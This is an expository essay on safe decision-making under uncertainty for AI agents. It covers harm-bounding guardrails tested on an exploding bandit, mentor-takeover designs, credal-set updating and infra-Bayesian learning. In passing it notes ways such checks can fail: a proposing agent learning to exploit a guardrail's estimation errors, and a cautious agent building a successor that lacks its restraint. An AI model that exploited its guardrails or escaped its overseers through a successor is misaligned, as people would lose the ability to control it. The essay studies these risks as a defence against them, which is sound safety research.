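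Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, without knowing their average rewards. Each of the ten arms had a visible list showing which of ten features it had. A hidden list determined which features counted toward the reward. An arm's average reward was the number of these features it had, and each actual reward included random noise. The agent began by giving equal weight to all 1,024 possible hidden lists.

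If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so the arms that paid best were also the most dangerous. The threshold was an estimate of the average reward that the best arm could be expected to have. An episode lasted at most 25 steps, and ended early if the guardrail blocked every arm. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails at several limits on the probability of an explosion:

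| Guardrail's estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|
| Probability under the true hidden list, which a real guardrail would not know | Almost no explosions at low limits, many at a limit of 0.1 |
| Average over all hidden lists | No explosions at low limits, frequent ones at higher limits |
| Highest estimate in the set defined by α | Depends strongly on α |
| Estimate from the list with the largest product of weight and harm | About as cautious as a low α |

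With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected an arm, and explosions were frequent. Taking more risk increased reward up to a point, but at a limit of 0.1, raising α further eventually made the bandit explode so early that reward began to fall. With middling values of α, the guardrail performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse.

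The theorem applies only at the cautious end of this range. Each hidden list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so 90 per cent assurance requires an α below about 0.0001. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the set to a plain average when α is high enough to let the agent do much.

Knowing the truth did not prevent explosions at the limit of 0.1, because the limit applied to each step separately. An agent that took a 10 per cent risk 25 times would have about a 93 per cent chance of an explosion.

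Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the highest estimate in the set was at least as high as the true probability of harm. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions whose true probability of harm was one half, the estimate was usually too low when α was large, so the good overall result came from the less dangerous actions. Anyone testing such a guardrail should therefore report its errors on dangerous actions separately.

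### What the guarantees assume

Both guarantees require the true model to be on the list with a positive prior weight. If it isn't, a cut-off can remove a false hypothesis that was still useful. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent watching a fair coin whose only hypotheses are two opposite biases, such as 60 per cent heads and 40 per cent heads. The posterior never settles, and each hypothesis repeatedly gets nearly all the weight.

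For instance, after ten more heads than tails, the 60 per cent hypothesis has a weight of 0.98. An agent with β = 0.95 then drops the other hypothesis and calculates a floor of 60 for a bet that pays 100 on heads, although the true expected payoff is 50. If the agent had kept both hypotheses, its floor would have been 40, which is below the true payoff even though neither hypothesis is correct.

The usual way to ensure that the true model is on the list is to include a vast number of models and give simpler ones more weight, but this makes the true model's prior weight tiny. If each extra bit in a model's description halves its weight, a true model that takes 100 bits to describe starts at about 10⁻³⁰. Before any learning, 1 − β or α would have to be even smaller to keep the true model. The agent would then leave out almost nothing, so it would behave much like one that takes the worst case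 over every model.

The guarantees also assume the agent can calculate the posterior. The bandit had few enough hypotheses for an exact calculation, but Cohen and Hutter say their agent is tractable only when its models are very simple. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio suggests training neural networks to estimate the posterior. He argues that these estimates can converge on the correct values as computing power grows, even with limited data, so more computing power could make a system safer.

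Bengio and colleagues expect the set defined by α to be much harder to approximate than the posterior, so a good estimate of the posterior would not be enough. They also warn that the agent proposing actions might learn to exploit errors in the guardrail's estimates. Extra computing power would not add a missing hypothesis to the list.

### Designs from 2025 and 2026

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) identifies a weakness in reward guarantees like Cohen and Hutter's. These guarantees compare the agent with the mentor only from the situation the agent has already reached, so an agent that has ruined everything counts as successful if the mentor could do no better from there. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the total rewards that the agent and the mentor earn from the same initial state, so early disasters count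 against the agent.

Their agent needs no posterior. It compares its situation with earlier ones and asks the mentor for help when the situation is unfamiliar. They prove that both its average shortfall per step and the rate at which it asks for help fall to zero over time. However, learning can be very slow when situations differ in many ways. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the average shortfall after T steps is proportional to T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, a million steps reduce the bound to about 3 per cent of its starting value when n is 1, but only to about 53 per cent when n is 10.

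*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the worst case with an average. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. The agent comes to expect rewards near the top of the range it thinks possible, so it has little to gain from anything new and much to lose. Whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them, but they do so less and less often.

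If p is the probability that rewards will be −L from now on, the agent's value is at most 1 − (L + 1) × p. If L is 999, p = 0.002 is enough to bring in the mentor. This uses the same sensitivity to hypotheses with small weights and enormous stakes that made M6 a problem for averaging.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent is never the first to cause a given event that a short program can recognize. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the program but does not depend on the truth's prior weight. They consider this bound tighter than the one from 2020. They also prove how quickly the agent catches up with the best of several mentors. The expected number of mentor takeovers for safety is at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w), where γ (gamma) is the factor by which the agent discounts each later reward. With L at 999, γ at 0.99 and w at 0.01, that is about 460,000 steps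 over the agent's lifetime. Guarding against events that take one more bit to describe roughly doubles this limit.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the design still has serious limitations. No computer could run the agent exactly. The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it avoids beneficial events that its mentors never bring about. It might also build a successor that lacks its restraint, and a mentor who took over later might be unable to stop that successor.

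Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, also return to a single posterior. They propose training a network to approximate it, then withholding any answer if the network predicts that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much. Their safety proof concerns the risk that training produces a network which underestimates harm in a coordinated way. In the proof, they measure danger by the posterior rather than by the true state of the world, and they leave corrections for limited data and computing power to future work. The guardrail could therefore allow a harmful answer if the posterior gave too little probability to the harm, even if the network matched the posterior perfectly.

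## How does a worst-case reasoner learn from evidence?

Cohen and Hutter's agent updates a single set of weights by Bayes' rule and then takes the worst case. An agent with a credal set has no single set of weights, so it usually applies Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in the set and then takes the worst case over the results. Economists call this prior-by-prior updating.

Take the agent that is sure M1 is twice as probable as M2 but allows M3's weight, p, to be anything from 0.05 to 0.5. The surprising observation from the first example, which is nine times as probable under M3 as under M1 or M2, turns each p into 9p/(1 + 8p). The opposite observation turns each p into p/(9 − 8p).

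| Observation | Range of p afterwards | Lowest expected payoffs for Bold, Moderate and Safe | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 to 0.5 | 21.7, 39.2, 30 | Moderate |
| Surprising | 0.32 to 0.9 | −35.7, 23.8, 30 | Safe |
| Opposite | 0.006 to 0.1 | 79, 54.5, 30 | Bold |

This agent responds to evidence, unlike one that takes the worst case directly over M1, M2 and M3. Its range also narrows if similar observations keep arriving. After three surprising ones, p lies between 0.97 and 0.999. But a single observation can widen the range, as the surprising one did here. Three difficulties can also arise that an agent with one prior does not face in the same form.

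### Sets too wide to learn from

Suppose the agent rules out only 0 and 1 as values of p. It then makes ten observations, each nine times as probable under M1 and M2 as under M3. Together they divide the odds of M3 by about 3.5 billion. But the set includes a prior that put those odds at about 3.5 billion to one in favor of M3, and under that prior M3 still has a probability of about one half. Every posterior weight between 0 and 1 follows from some prior in the set, so the range still runs from 0 to 1, which philosophers call inertia, and the agent still picks Safe.

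Slightly restricting the set removes the inertia. If the upper limit on p is 0.99, the agent moves from Safe to Moderate after two such observations and to Bold after three. If the limit is 0.999999, it reaches Bold after seven. Epsilon-contamination causes no inertia in this example unless ε is 1, because M3's weight can't exceed 0.1 + 0.9ε. Putting ordinary prior weights on several narrower credal sets can also restore learning.

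A Bayesian with a single prior can be just as unresponsive to evidence. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, point out that someone who initially assigns zero probability to smoking being dangerous will continue to do so whatever the evidence, without violating any of Savage's axioms. But a Bayesian has such a prior only if they choose it, while an agent that tries to assume nothing automatically includes it among its priors.

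### Dilation

Someone tosses a fair coin and hides the result. The agent gives heads a probability of 1/2. It knows nothing about a claim E except that E is unrelated to the coin, so its credal set includes every probability e from 0 to 1 for E. A reliable witness who knows how the coin landed and whether E is true then reports either "heads if and only if E is true" or "heads if and only if E is false".

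Suppose the witness gives the first report. It is correct if the coin landed heads and E is true, which has probability e/2, or if the coin landed tails and E is false, which has probability (1 − e)/2. These add up to 1/2, so the probability of heads given the report is e. The probability of heads was exactly 1/2 before the report and can now be anything from 0 to 1. If the witness gives the second report instead, the probability of heads is 1 − e, which has the same range. Seidenfeld and Wasserman studied this effect, called dilation, in 1993.

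Each individual prior updates normally. If e is 0.3, the probability of heads moves to 0.3 after one report and 0.7 after the other, and these average 1/2. The agent loses precision because its worst case comes from a different prior after each report, e = 0 after the first and e = 1 after the second.

The loss affects decisions. A ticket that pays 6 on heads has a lowest expected payoff of 3 before the witness reports and 0 after either report. If the ticket costs 2, the agent would buy it now but refuse it later, and it knows this in advance. It would therefore pay up to 1 on top of the price to buy the ticket without hearing the witness.

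Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that this conflicts with a result by Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good that free information is worth having before a final decision. For example, an agent that averages over the hypotheses with the original weights expects 79 from Bold. If it can first see whether the surprising observation occurs, it will pick Moderate when the observation occurs and Bold otherwise, which raises its expected payoff to about 82.

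One defence of dilation is that the report has turned a question about a fair coin into a question about E, on which the agent has no evidence. That explains the wide range after the report, but an agent that foresees refusing the ticket still finds the refusal just as unwelcome.

More data does not always remove dilation. In *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, Stewart and Nielsen describe dilation as a short-run phenomenon that its discoverers contrasted with theorems in which different priors converge on the same posterior. However, *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that dilation also appears in certain robust Bayesian models as the number of observations grows without limit.

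### News that reverses a plan

The third difficulty arises with Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Someone draws a ball and will tell the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent wins 6 units. If not, the agent bets on red or black and wins 6 units if the bet is right.

Before the news, planning to bet on black amounts to betting on "black or yellow", and planning to bet on red amounts to betting on "red or yellow". The agent prefers "black or yellow", as before, so it plans to bet on black.

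The reasoner then learns that the ball is not yellow. If a prior gave black a probability of x, the updated probability is x/(1/3 + x). Since x can be anything from 0 to 2/3, black's probability now lies between 0 and 2/3, and red's between 1/3 and 1.

| Bet if the ball is not yellow | Lowest probability of winning, before the news | Lowest probability of winning, after the news |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 2/3 | 0 |
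| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The agent switches to red because, once yellow is impossible, the prize for yellow no longer protects it if the urn has no black balls. It switches even though it always knew that it would hear this news before placing the bet.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that an agent that does not foresee the switch can lose money needlessly. Suppose it can either take the "red or yellow" bet now or pay 0.1 to choose a colour after the news. Waiting and then betting on black has a lowest expected payoff of 3.9, against 2 for betting now, so the agent pays to wait. After the news it bets on red instead, and ends up with the bet it could have had for free. Siniscalchi agrees that such naivety is irrational, though his reply, *Two out of three ain't bad*, otherwise defends ambiguity aversion.

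An agent that foresees the switch knows that waiting will lead it to bet on red, whose lowest expected payoff is 2. If it can bet on black before learning whether the ball is yellow, it can raise that minimum to 4. It would therefore pay up to 2 units not to be told.

Siniscalchi traces the trouble to the Ellsberg pattern itself, not to the worst-case rule in particular. Consequentialism means that an agent's choice at any point depends only on what can still happen and what it would then receive. Dynamic consistency means that the agent remains willing to carry out the plan it thought best at the start. Together these two properties are equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle plus the usual way of updating. Ellsberg's common pattern of choices violates the sure-thing principle, so anyone who chooses that way has to relax consequentialism, dynamic consistency or both.

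### What the remedies cost

The remedies change either the agent's plan or what it does after the news. Here is how they work out for the urn, and for a variant in which a yellow ball pays nothing:

| Method | Yellow pays 6: plan, then choice | Yellow pays nothing: plan, then choice |
|---|---|---|
| Update every prior | Black, then red | Red, then red |
| Make the set rectangular | Red, then red | Red, then red |
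| Let the update depend on the plan | Black, then black | Red, then red |
| Keep only the best-predicting prior | Black, then black | Red, then black |
| Commit to the plan | Black, then black | Red, then red |

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed rectangular sets in a 2003 paper. A set is rectangular if it contains every hypothesis made by combining one member's probabilities for the news with, for each possible piece of news, any member's probabilities after it. In the urn, yellow's probability can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and red's probability if the ball is not yellow can be anything from 1/3 to 1. If every combination is allowed, red's overall probability can be anything from 1/9 to 1, and "black or yellow" may have a probability of 0. The agent therefore plans to bet on red and does so, which makes it consistent, but its set ignores the one proportion it knew, that exactly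 a third of the balls are red. In the witness example, a rectangular set would give heads any probability from 0 to 1 before the report, although the coin is fair.

Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent expects to learn. If the agent were going to learn whether the ball is red, the original set would be rectangular, because red always has a probability of 1/3 and black can have any share of the remainder. The agent would therefore need different beliefs about the same urn depending on what it was going to learn. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* explains that Epstein and Schneider had to limit updating to certain events because otherwise their strong form of dynamic consistency would have reduced the agent to an ordinary Bayesian. *Dynamically Consistent Preferences Under Imprecise Probabilistic Information* (Riedel, Tallon and Vergopoulos, 2017) distinguishes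 an agent's objective information from its subjective priors, and also finds that dynamic consistency implies rectangular sets.

Statisticians studying repeated trials often assume that the order of the results doesn't matter, so that heads then tails is as probable as tails then heads. Knox (2003), in *Foundations for Learning How to Invest when Returns are Uncertain*, shows that a reasoner who has multiple priors and follows consequentialism cannot make this assumption for every prior. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.4 on every toss or 0.6 on every toss. A rectangular set that includes both possibilities also includes a coin with a chance of 0.4 on the first toss and 0.6 on the second, for which heads then tails has a probability of 0.16 and tails then heads 0.36. Knox instead relaxes consequentialism and allows a wider class of sets, which he calls prismatic.

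Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993) studied update rules that also take account of payoffs in events that did not happen. The agent compares bets on red and black as if yellow were still possible and paid a fixed amount. If that amount is 6, the lowest expected payoffs are 4 for black and 2 for red, as they were before the news. If the amount is 0, they are 0 for black and 2 for red. An agent that sets the amount to what yellow would actually have paid never reverses its plan.

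*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) obtains the same consistency by applying Bayes' rule to only some of the priors. The choice of priors depends on the agent's preferences, the news and the available choices. One of the paper's rules keeps as much ambiguity as the plan allows. Here it drops every urn with fewer than 15 black balls. Red and black then each have a lowest probability of 1/3, so the agent has no reason to abandon black. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2009) extends the approach to other models of ambiguity aversion and to regret, and *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) provides algorithms that it describes as easy to implement. An agent that updates this way has to remember its plan and the choices it had, because its new beliefs depend on them as well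 as on the news.

Discarding priors that predicted badly requires less memory. Under the strictest version of this rule, the agent keeps only the priors that gave the highest probability to what happened. The news "not yellow" was certain if the urn held 60 black balls and no yellow ones, so the agent keeps only that composition and bets on black. This preserves the plan when yellow pays 6 but reverses it when yellow pays nothing. The agent also becomes certain of the urn's contents after one draw, even though an urn with 60 yellow balls would produce the same news a third of the time.

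A milder version keeps every prior that gave the news at least half as much probability as any other prior did. In the urn example, this also happens to drop exactly the compositions with fewer than 15 black balls. It also prevents inertia. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, a single observation that favours M1 and M2 by nine to one leaves M3 with a weight of at most 0.125, and the agent picks Bold. But it doesn't prevent dilation, because every prior gave the witness's report a probability of 1/2, so the agent discards none of them.

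Committing to a plan in advance solves both dilation and the reversal. The agent scores each complete plan by its lowest expected payoff before any evidence arrives, picks the best and then follows it. The fishery manager could do this by fixing a quota for each possible survey result. The number of plans makes this difficult. With three actions and five yes-or-no observations, there are 3³², or about 1.9 × 10¹⁵, plans. The agent must also foresee every observation that might matter, and it needs a way to bind itself to the plan, which may look wrong by the agent's later standards.

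### Would a rational agent refuse free information?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think paying to avoid evidence discredits the preferences that lead to it. They think a statistician who chose not to look at all the available data should feel embarrassed. They find avoiding evidence especially odd in a theory usually motivated by a lack of reliable information.

Siniscalchi answers that the agent is not averse to information as such. By betting before the news instead of waiting, the agent gives up information but gains the ability to commit. He compares this to preferring an even chance of 10 or nothing to a sure 2, which doesn't show a taste for risk because the gamble also has a higher average. If the agent could commit to any plan, information could never hurt it, because it could plan to ignore the news.

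He adds that in the urn problem even a Bayesian would gain nothing from the news, since every bet available after it is also available before. He therefore changes the example so that one ticket wins 6 on red or yellow and another wins 6 on black only. Without news, the red-or-yellow ticket is better, with a lowest expected payoff of 2. If the agent could learn whether the ball is yellow and commit to taking the black ticket if it is not, it would win on black or yellow, for an expected payoff of 4. The news is therefore worth 2. Without commitment, the agent would switch to the red-or-yellow ticket after hearing "not yellow", and the news would be worth nothing. Siniscalchi has another example in which information keeps part of its value even without commitment.

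Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipated an appeal to commitment. A smoker throws away his cigarettes to guard against an urge he can't reason away, and a player in a game may commit to influence an opponent. They argue that neither reason applies to an agent facing an urn, because it created its own decision model and can change it if it dislikes the results. Siniscalchi replies that the agent may have reflected on its preferences and kept them. He sees no objective way to class the urge to smoke as legitimate and the later preference for red as something to eliminate.

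His reply shows that the agent's behaviour is coherent given its preferences, but gives little help to someone still deciding which rule to adopt. For that person, the prospect of paying to stay ignorant is a real drawback of prior-by-prior updating, and how serious it is depends on how easily they can commit.

### Sunk costs

Agents that stick to their plans face a different objection. Suppose a yellow ball pays 6 if the agent first spends 1 unit, and otherwise it pays nothing. If the agent spends the unit and plans to bet on black, its lowest expected payoff is 4 − 1 = 3. If it doesn't spend the unit, its best plan is to bet on red, whose lowest expected payoff is 2. So it spends the unit.

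If the ball is not yellow, the unit is gone and can't affect anything that follows. Yet a dynamically consistent agent bets on black if it spent the unit and on red if it did not. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who devised an example of this kind, compare this behavior to the mistake of letting sunk costs influence a decision.

Siniscalchi points out that the cost is not essential. If it were zero, the agent would still bet on black when yellow would have paid 6 and on red when yellow would have paid nothing. The cost only affects which of these situations the agent chooses to be in. He regards dependence on forgone payoffs as the defining feature of this approach, so the example shows what the approach's supporters already accept.

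Siniscalchi nevertheless has his own objection to Hanany and Klibanoff's method. Suppose the agent knows that the urn holds exactly 30 red balls and at most 30 black ones. If yellow pays 6, the plans to bet on red and on black both have a lowest expected payoff of 4. An agent that settles on black can justify it after the news only by dropping every possible composition of the urn except 30 balls of each colour, which leaves no ambiguity. If yellow pays nothing, the agent plans to bet on red and keeps every composition. The agent's uncertainty about the urn can therefore depend on what yellow pays, even when the news is the same. Ellsberg and most later writers took ambiguity to reflect the quality of a person's information, so this objection is harder to dismiss than the one about sunk costs.

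### Giving up a complete ranking

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that theories of ambiguity aversion have not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational, but he still uses sets of priors. He starts from Bewley's model, in which an agent prefers one option to another only if it is better under every prior. Both before and after the news, betting on black is better than betting on red if the urn holds more than 30 black balls and worse if it holds fewer. The agent has no preference between the bets at either time, so prior-by-prior updating does not reverse a preference.

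The reasoner still has to choose a colour, and if it does so by taking the worst case, the reversal returns. Nehring proposes choosing for robustness instead, and accepts that the best choice between two options may then depend on what else is available. He also suggests that if ambiguity aversion is rational, trouble with planning over time may be a real feature of acting under ambiguity that people have to get used to.

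Gilboa and colleagues make a similar point about a public health official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and cause others, and nobody knows the probabilities. They conclude that there may be no perfectly rational decision here, and that the official has to weigh being consistent against being able to justify the beliefs behind the choice.

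## Can an agent average over some uncertainty and assume the worst about the rest?

The official deciding on the vaccine may have good estimates of how common the disease is but no basis for estimating how often the vaccine does harm. She could average over the first uncertainty and take the worst case over the second. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, builds this split into the agent's hypotheses. Each hypothesis, called a law, is a credal set that fixes some probabilities and leaves others open. Kosoy discussed the theory in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021).

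### A weighted sum of minima

The agent finds an action's lowest expected payoff within each law, then averages these minimums using the weights of the laws:

Score(a) = sum over all laws k of w(k) × (minimum over all distributions P in k of the expected payoff of a under P)

Suppose the agent puts M1 and M2 in one law with a weight of 0.9, and M3 in another with a weight of 0.1. The scores are:

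- Bold: 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × (−50) = 67
- Moderate: 0.9 × 55 + 0.1 × 20 = 51.5
- Safe: 30

The agent picks Bold. Now suppose M1 has its own law with a weight of 0.6, and M2 and M3 share one with a weight of 0.4:

- Bold: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−50) = 40
- Moderate: 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44
- Safe: 30

The agent now picks Moderate, because it no longer assumes anything about how the 0.4 divides between M2 and M3. If each model has its own law, the agent follows the mixture rule, and if all three share one law, it follows the worst-case rule.

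For a single choice, this is also a worst case over one credal set. In the second grouping, that set contains every weighting that gives M1 exactly 0.6. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) combines laws in the same way. Epsilon-contamination is another example. It gives a weight of 1 − ε to a law that contains only the original prior and a weight of ε to a law that contains every possible weighting.

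Dividing the set into laws matters when the agent learns, because evidence can move weight from one law to another. To stay consistent with its plans, the agent also records the payoff it would have expected under each distribution in the events that the evidence rules out, much as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's payoff-dependent updating. If every law contains a single distribution, the method reduces to Bayes' rule.

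### Worlds outside every hypothesis

The main reason for the theory is that the true world may not be on any list of hypotheses an agent could use. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example in which an agent assumes that a coin has a fixed probability of heads and starts by treating every value as equally likely. The coin actually produces one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each long run of heads, about two thirds of all results have been heads, so the agent expects more heads just as an even longer run of tails begins. Its forecast swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

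Adding hypotheses does not solve the problem in general. The world contains the computer that runs the agent, and often people and machines that model the agent, so an exact model of the world would need more computation than the agent has. The essay quotes Kosoy's complaint that "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

A law can be true of a world that is too complex to model. If the agent learns that the law holds, it can secure the payoff that the law guarantees, whatever the rest of the world does. The agent only has to assume that the world has some regularities simple enough to find and use, not that the whole world is simple.

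*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of an agent that sets a city's traffic lights each day. One road runs from a residential area to the beach, another runs from the same area to the cinema, and a third crosses both. Residents make a steady average number of leisure trips, but how many of these are to the beach depends on the weather, the films showing and perhaps the lights themselves. Each law fixes the average number of leisure trips and the average number of trips on the third road, and allows any split of leisure trips between beach and cinema.

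Suppose the lights at both junctions have a 60-second cycle. A driver whose light is red for r seconds of each cycle waits r²/120 seconds on average, because the chance of meeting a red light is r/60 and the average wait at one is r/2. If the light is red for 20 seconds on the beach road and 40 on the cinema road, leisure drivers wait 3.3 seconds on average when they all go to the beach and 13.3 when they all go to the cinema. If both lights are red for 30 seconds, they wait 7.5 seconds on average wherever they go.

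The agent therefore doesn't need to predict the split, but it does need to learn how heavy the crossing traffic is. To minimize total waiting under the worst split, it should give both leisure roads 30 seconds of red if there are two leisure drivers for every crossing driver, and 20 seconds if there are four.

An agent may also be unable to model an opponent that predicts its behaviour. In an example from *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a powerful predictor called Omega has two questions and chooses which one to ask. The answer to each is equally likely to be yes or no. The other player can decline to bet or can bet on an answer, winning 1.1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong.

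Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his bet does not influence the facts. Whatever single distribution he holds, one answer to the question is at least 50 per cent likely, so he expects to gain at least 0.05 by betting on it. But both of his answers would be right only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, Omega can ask him a question he will get wrong, so he loses 0.475 per bet on average.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that allows Omega's choice of question to depend on the answers in any way. Whatever bets she plans, some distribution in the set makes them lose on average, so she declines. If she could toss a coin that Omega could not predict, she could bet safely, because she would be right half the time on either question.

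A reader's comment on the essay questions whether an agent must be able to compute a hypothesis to learn it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network and returns one of two quantities, either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But the agent can find out which function it is with one question, by asking about a network in which every point connects to every other. The first function returns the number of points, and the second returns 1. A reply grants the example but argues that such cases are contrived. It is hard to see how anyone could write down a learnable class of hypotheses that included an exact description of the universe.

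### Infra-regret and learnability

To measure how well an agent learns, infra-Bayesians compare it with a rival that knows which law is true but not what will happen within it. Let V(π, k) be the lowest expected payoff of policy π over the distributions that law k allows. Then

Regret(π, k) = (maximum over all policies ρ of V(ρ, k)) − V(π, k)

Infra-regret(π) = sum over all laws k of w(k) × Regret(π, k)

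In the second grouping above, the best guaranteed payoff is 100 under the law for M1 and 30 under the law for M2 and M3. Bold has regrets of 0 and 80, so its infra-regret is 0.4 × 80 = 32. Moderate's infra-regret is 28 and Safe's is 42. Each figure is 72 minus the action's score, so minimizing infra-regret leads to the same choice as maximizing the score. Unlike Savage's minimax regret, infra-regret also ranks the actions in the same order whatever other actions are available.

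A collection of laws is learnable if an agent that does not know which law is true can still do almost as well as the rival in the long run. *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* expresses this with a discount factor γ, which approaches 1 as the agent becomes more patient. The agent may use a different policy π(γ) for each value of γ. With total payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the condition is

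Regret(π(γ), k) → 0 as γ → 1, for every law k in the collection

Not every collection meets this condition. Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors, and one law makes the left door fatal while another makes the right door fatal. The agent can't find out which law is true without risking a mistake it can never recover from.

If a list of laws is learnable and every law has a positive weight, an agent that minimizes infra-regret will learn the list. The proof starts with any policies that learn the list. Their regret under each law goes to zero, and a finite number of laws hold nearly all the weight, so their infra-regret goes to zero too. The agent's infra-regret is at least as low, so it also goes to zero. Infra-regret is a weighted sum of terms that can't be negative, so the agent's regret under each law must go to zero as well. For example, if the infra-regret is 0.001, the regret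 under a law with a weight of 0.01 is at most 0.1.

### Is the agent too pessimistic?

According to Kosoy, an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about what it does not know and can't learn. It has a prior over many laws, and one of them can cap the probability of a stroke in the next few seconds at a low value. The agent will learn that law and plan accordingly, whereas an agent that assumed the worst about everything would have to expect the stroke.

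Several laws can also be true at once. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that an agent with low regret under every law will earn, on average, at least about as much as the best guarantee among the true laws. If one law guarantees 30 per round, a more specific one guarantees 60, and both are true, the agent will eventually earn about 60 or more per round. This answers the charge of pessimism only if the list includes such specific laws, because an agent whose laws are all vague will stay cautious however much it observes.

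When the agent averages over laws, a law that gives every action the same lowest payoff does not affect its choice. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.05 to a law under which anything could happen, including a meteor strike, so every action's lowest payoff is −1,000. In the second grouping, the scores become −12 for Bold, −8.2 for Moderate and −21.5 for Safe. Their order is unchanged, but under the plain worst-case rule all three actions would tie.

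The possibility of a meteor can still justify small precautions. Suppose that calling one's parents loses 1 point in ordinary circumstances but gains 30 if a meteor is about to hit. If the agent gives the meteor a weight of 0.05, the call adds 0.05 × 30 − 0.95 × 1 = 0.55 points on average, so the agent makes it. With a weight of 0.01, the call isn't worth making. An agent that took the worst case over whether the meteor would hit might spend most of its time preparing for it.

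When the agent averages over laws, a hypothesis with a small weight can also change its choice if the stakes are enormous, as happens under the mixture rule. Suppose M6, under which Bold yields −100,000, has its own law with a weight of 0.001. Bold's score in the first grouping then falls from 67 to about −33, and the agent switches to Moderate.

### Why average over laws but not within them?

An agent that can't assign probabilities within a law seems to have little basis for assigning them to the laws themselves. It might be more consistent to use a credal set of weights for the laws as well.

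Kosoy suggests that an agent could start with an ordinary prior that favours simple hypotheses, then replace each hypothesis that is too hard to compute with a law that is easier to compute and is true whenever the hypothesis is. The laws would inherit the hypotheses' weights. Kosoy also suggests treating the weights as priorities, with less weight on complex laws because they take longer to learn. The theory also allows a credal set over laws, and Kosoy's regret bounds need no prior because they hold for every law in a class.

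It is more convincing to interpret the weights as priorities, because laws can overlap. A law that guarantees 30 and a stricter one that guarantees 60 can both be true, so weights that add up to one can't simply be each law's probability of being true. But priorities are less helpful for a single decision. The agent picked Bold under one grouping of M1, M2 and M3 and Moderate under the other, and the theory doesn't determine which grouping is right. The choice of weights matters less when the agent has enough time to learn, because if the list of laws is learnable, regret vanishes under every law with a positive weight. The objection is strongest for decisions the agent makes only once or before it has much evidence.

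### How fast can an agent learn?

Learnability concerns the long run and doesn't specify how fast the agent learns. Kosoy studied the speed of learning in bandit problems where the true law assigns each arm a credal set of outcome distributions. In each round, an imagined adversary picks any distribution from the chosen arm's set and can use the history so far to decide. Regret after N rounds is N times the best guaranteed payoff per round, minus the agent's expected total payoff against the harshest adversary.

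Kosoy's algorithm is optimistic about which law is true and pessimistic about what happens within it. Among the laws that fit the evidence so far, it picks the one with the highest guaranteed payoff and plays the best arm for that law. It repeats this arm until the average outcome can rule out a substantial part of the remaining laws. The agent earns at least the guaranteed payoff if the chosen law is true, and discards that law if the outcomes violate it.

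Kosoy proves that regret over N rounds grows no faster than √N, ignoring logarithmic factors, even with infinitely many arms. The bound on the average shortfall per round is therefore proportional to 1/√N, so it halves when the number of rounds quadruples. The constant in the regret bound grows with the square of the number of dimensions needed to describe a law. When the gap between the laws is clear enough, regret grows only with the logarithm of N, apart from similar factors.

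The proof requires laws that are equations, such as "the average number of leisure trips is 0.6". Laws that set only a minimum can be much harder to learn. In one family of such problems, where each arm is a point on a sphere in D dimensions, regret can grow at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)). That is N^0.8 in 11 dimensions and N^0.98 in 101, and the latter is barely better than not learning at all. This is a serious limitation because partial descriptions often take the form of a minimum.

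Appel and Kosoy extended the theory well beyond these bandits. Their general algorithm forecasts outcomes with an imaginary prediction market. Each law has a bettor who profits if the law is true and the market's forecasts conflict with it. Another bettor profits if the forecasts overstate the agent's reward. The algorithm sets the forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can then keep winning, so neither kind of error can persist for long.

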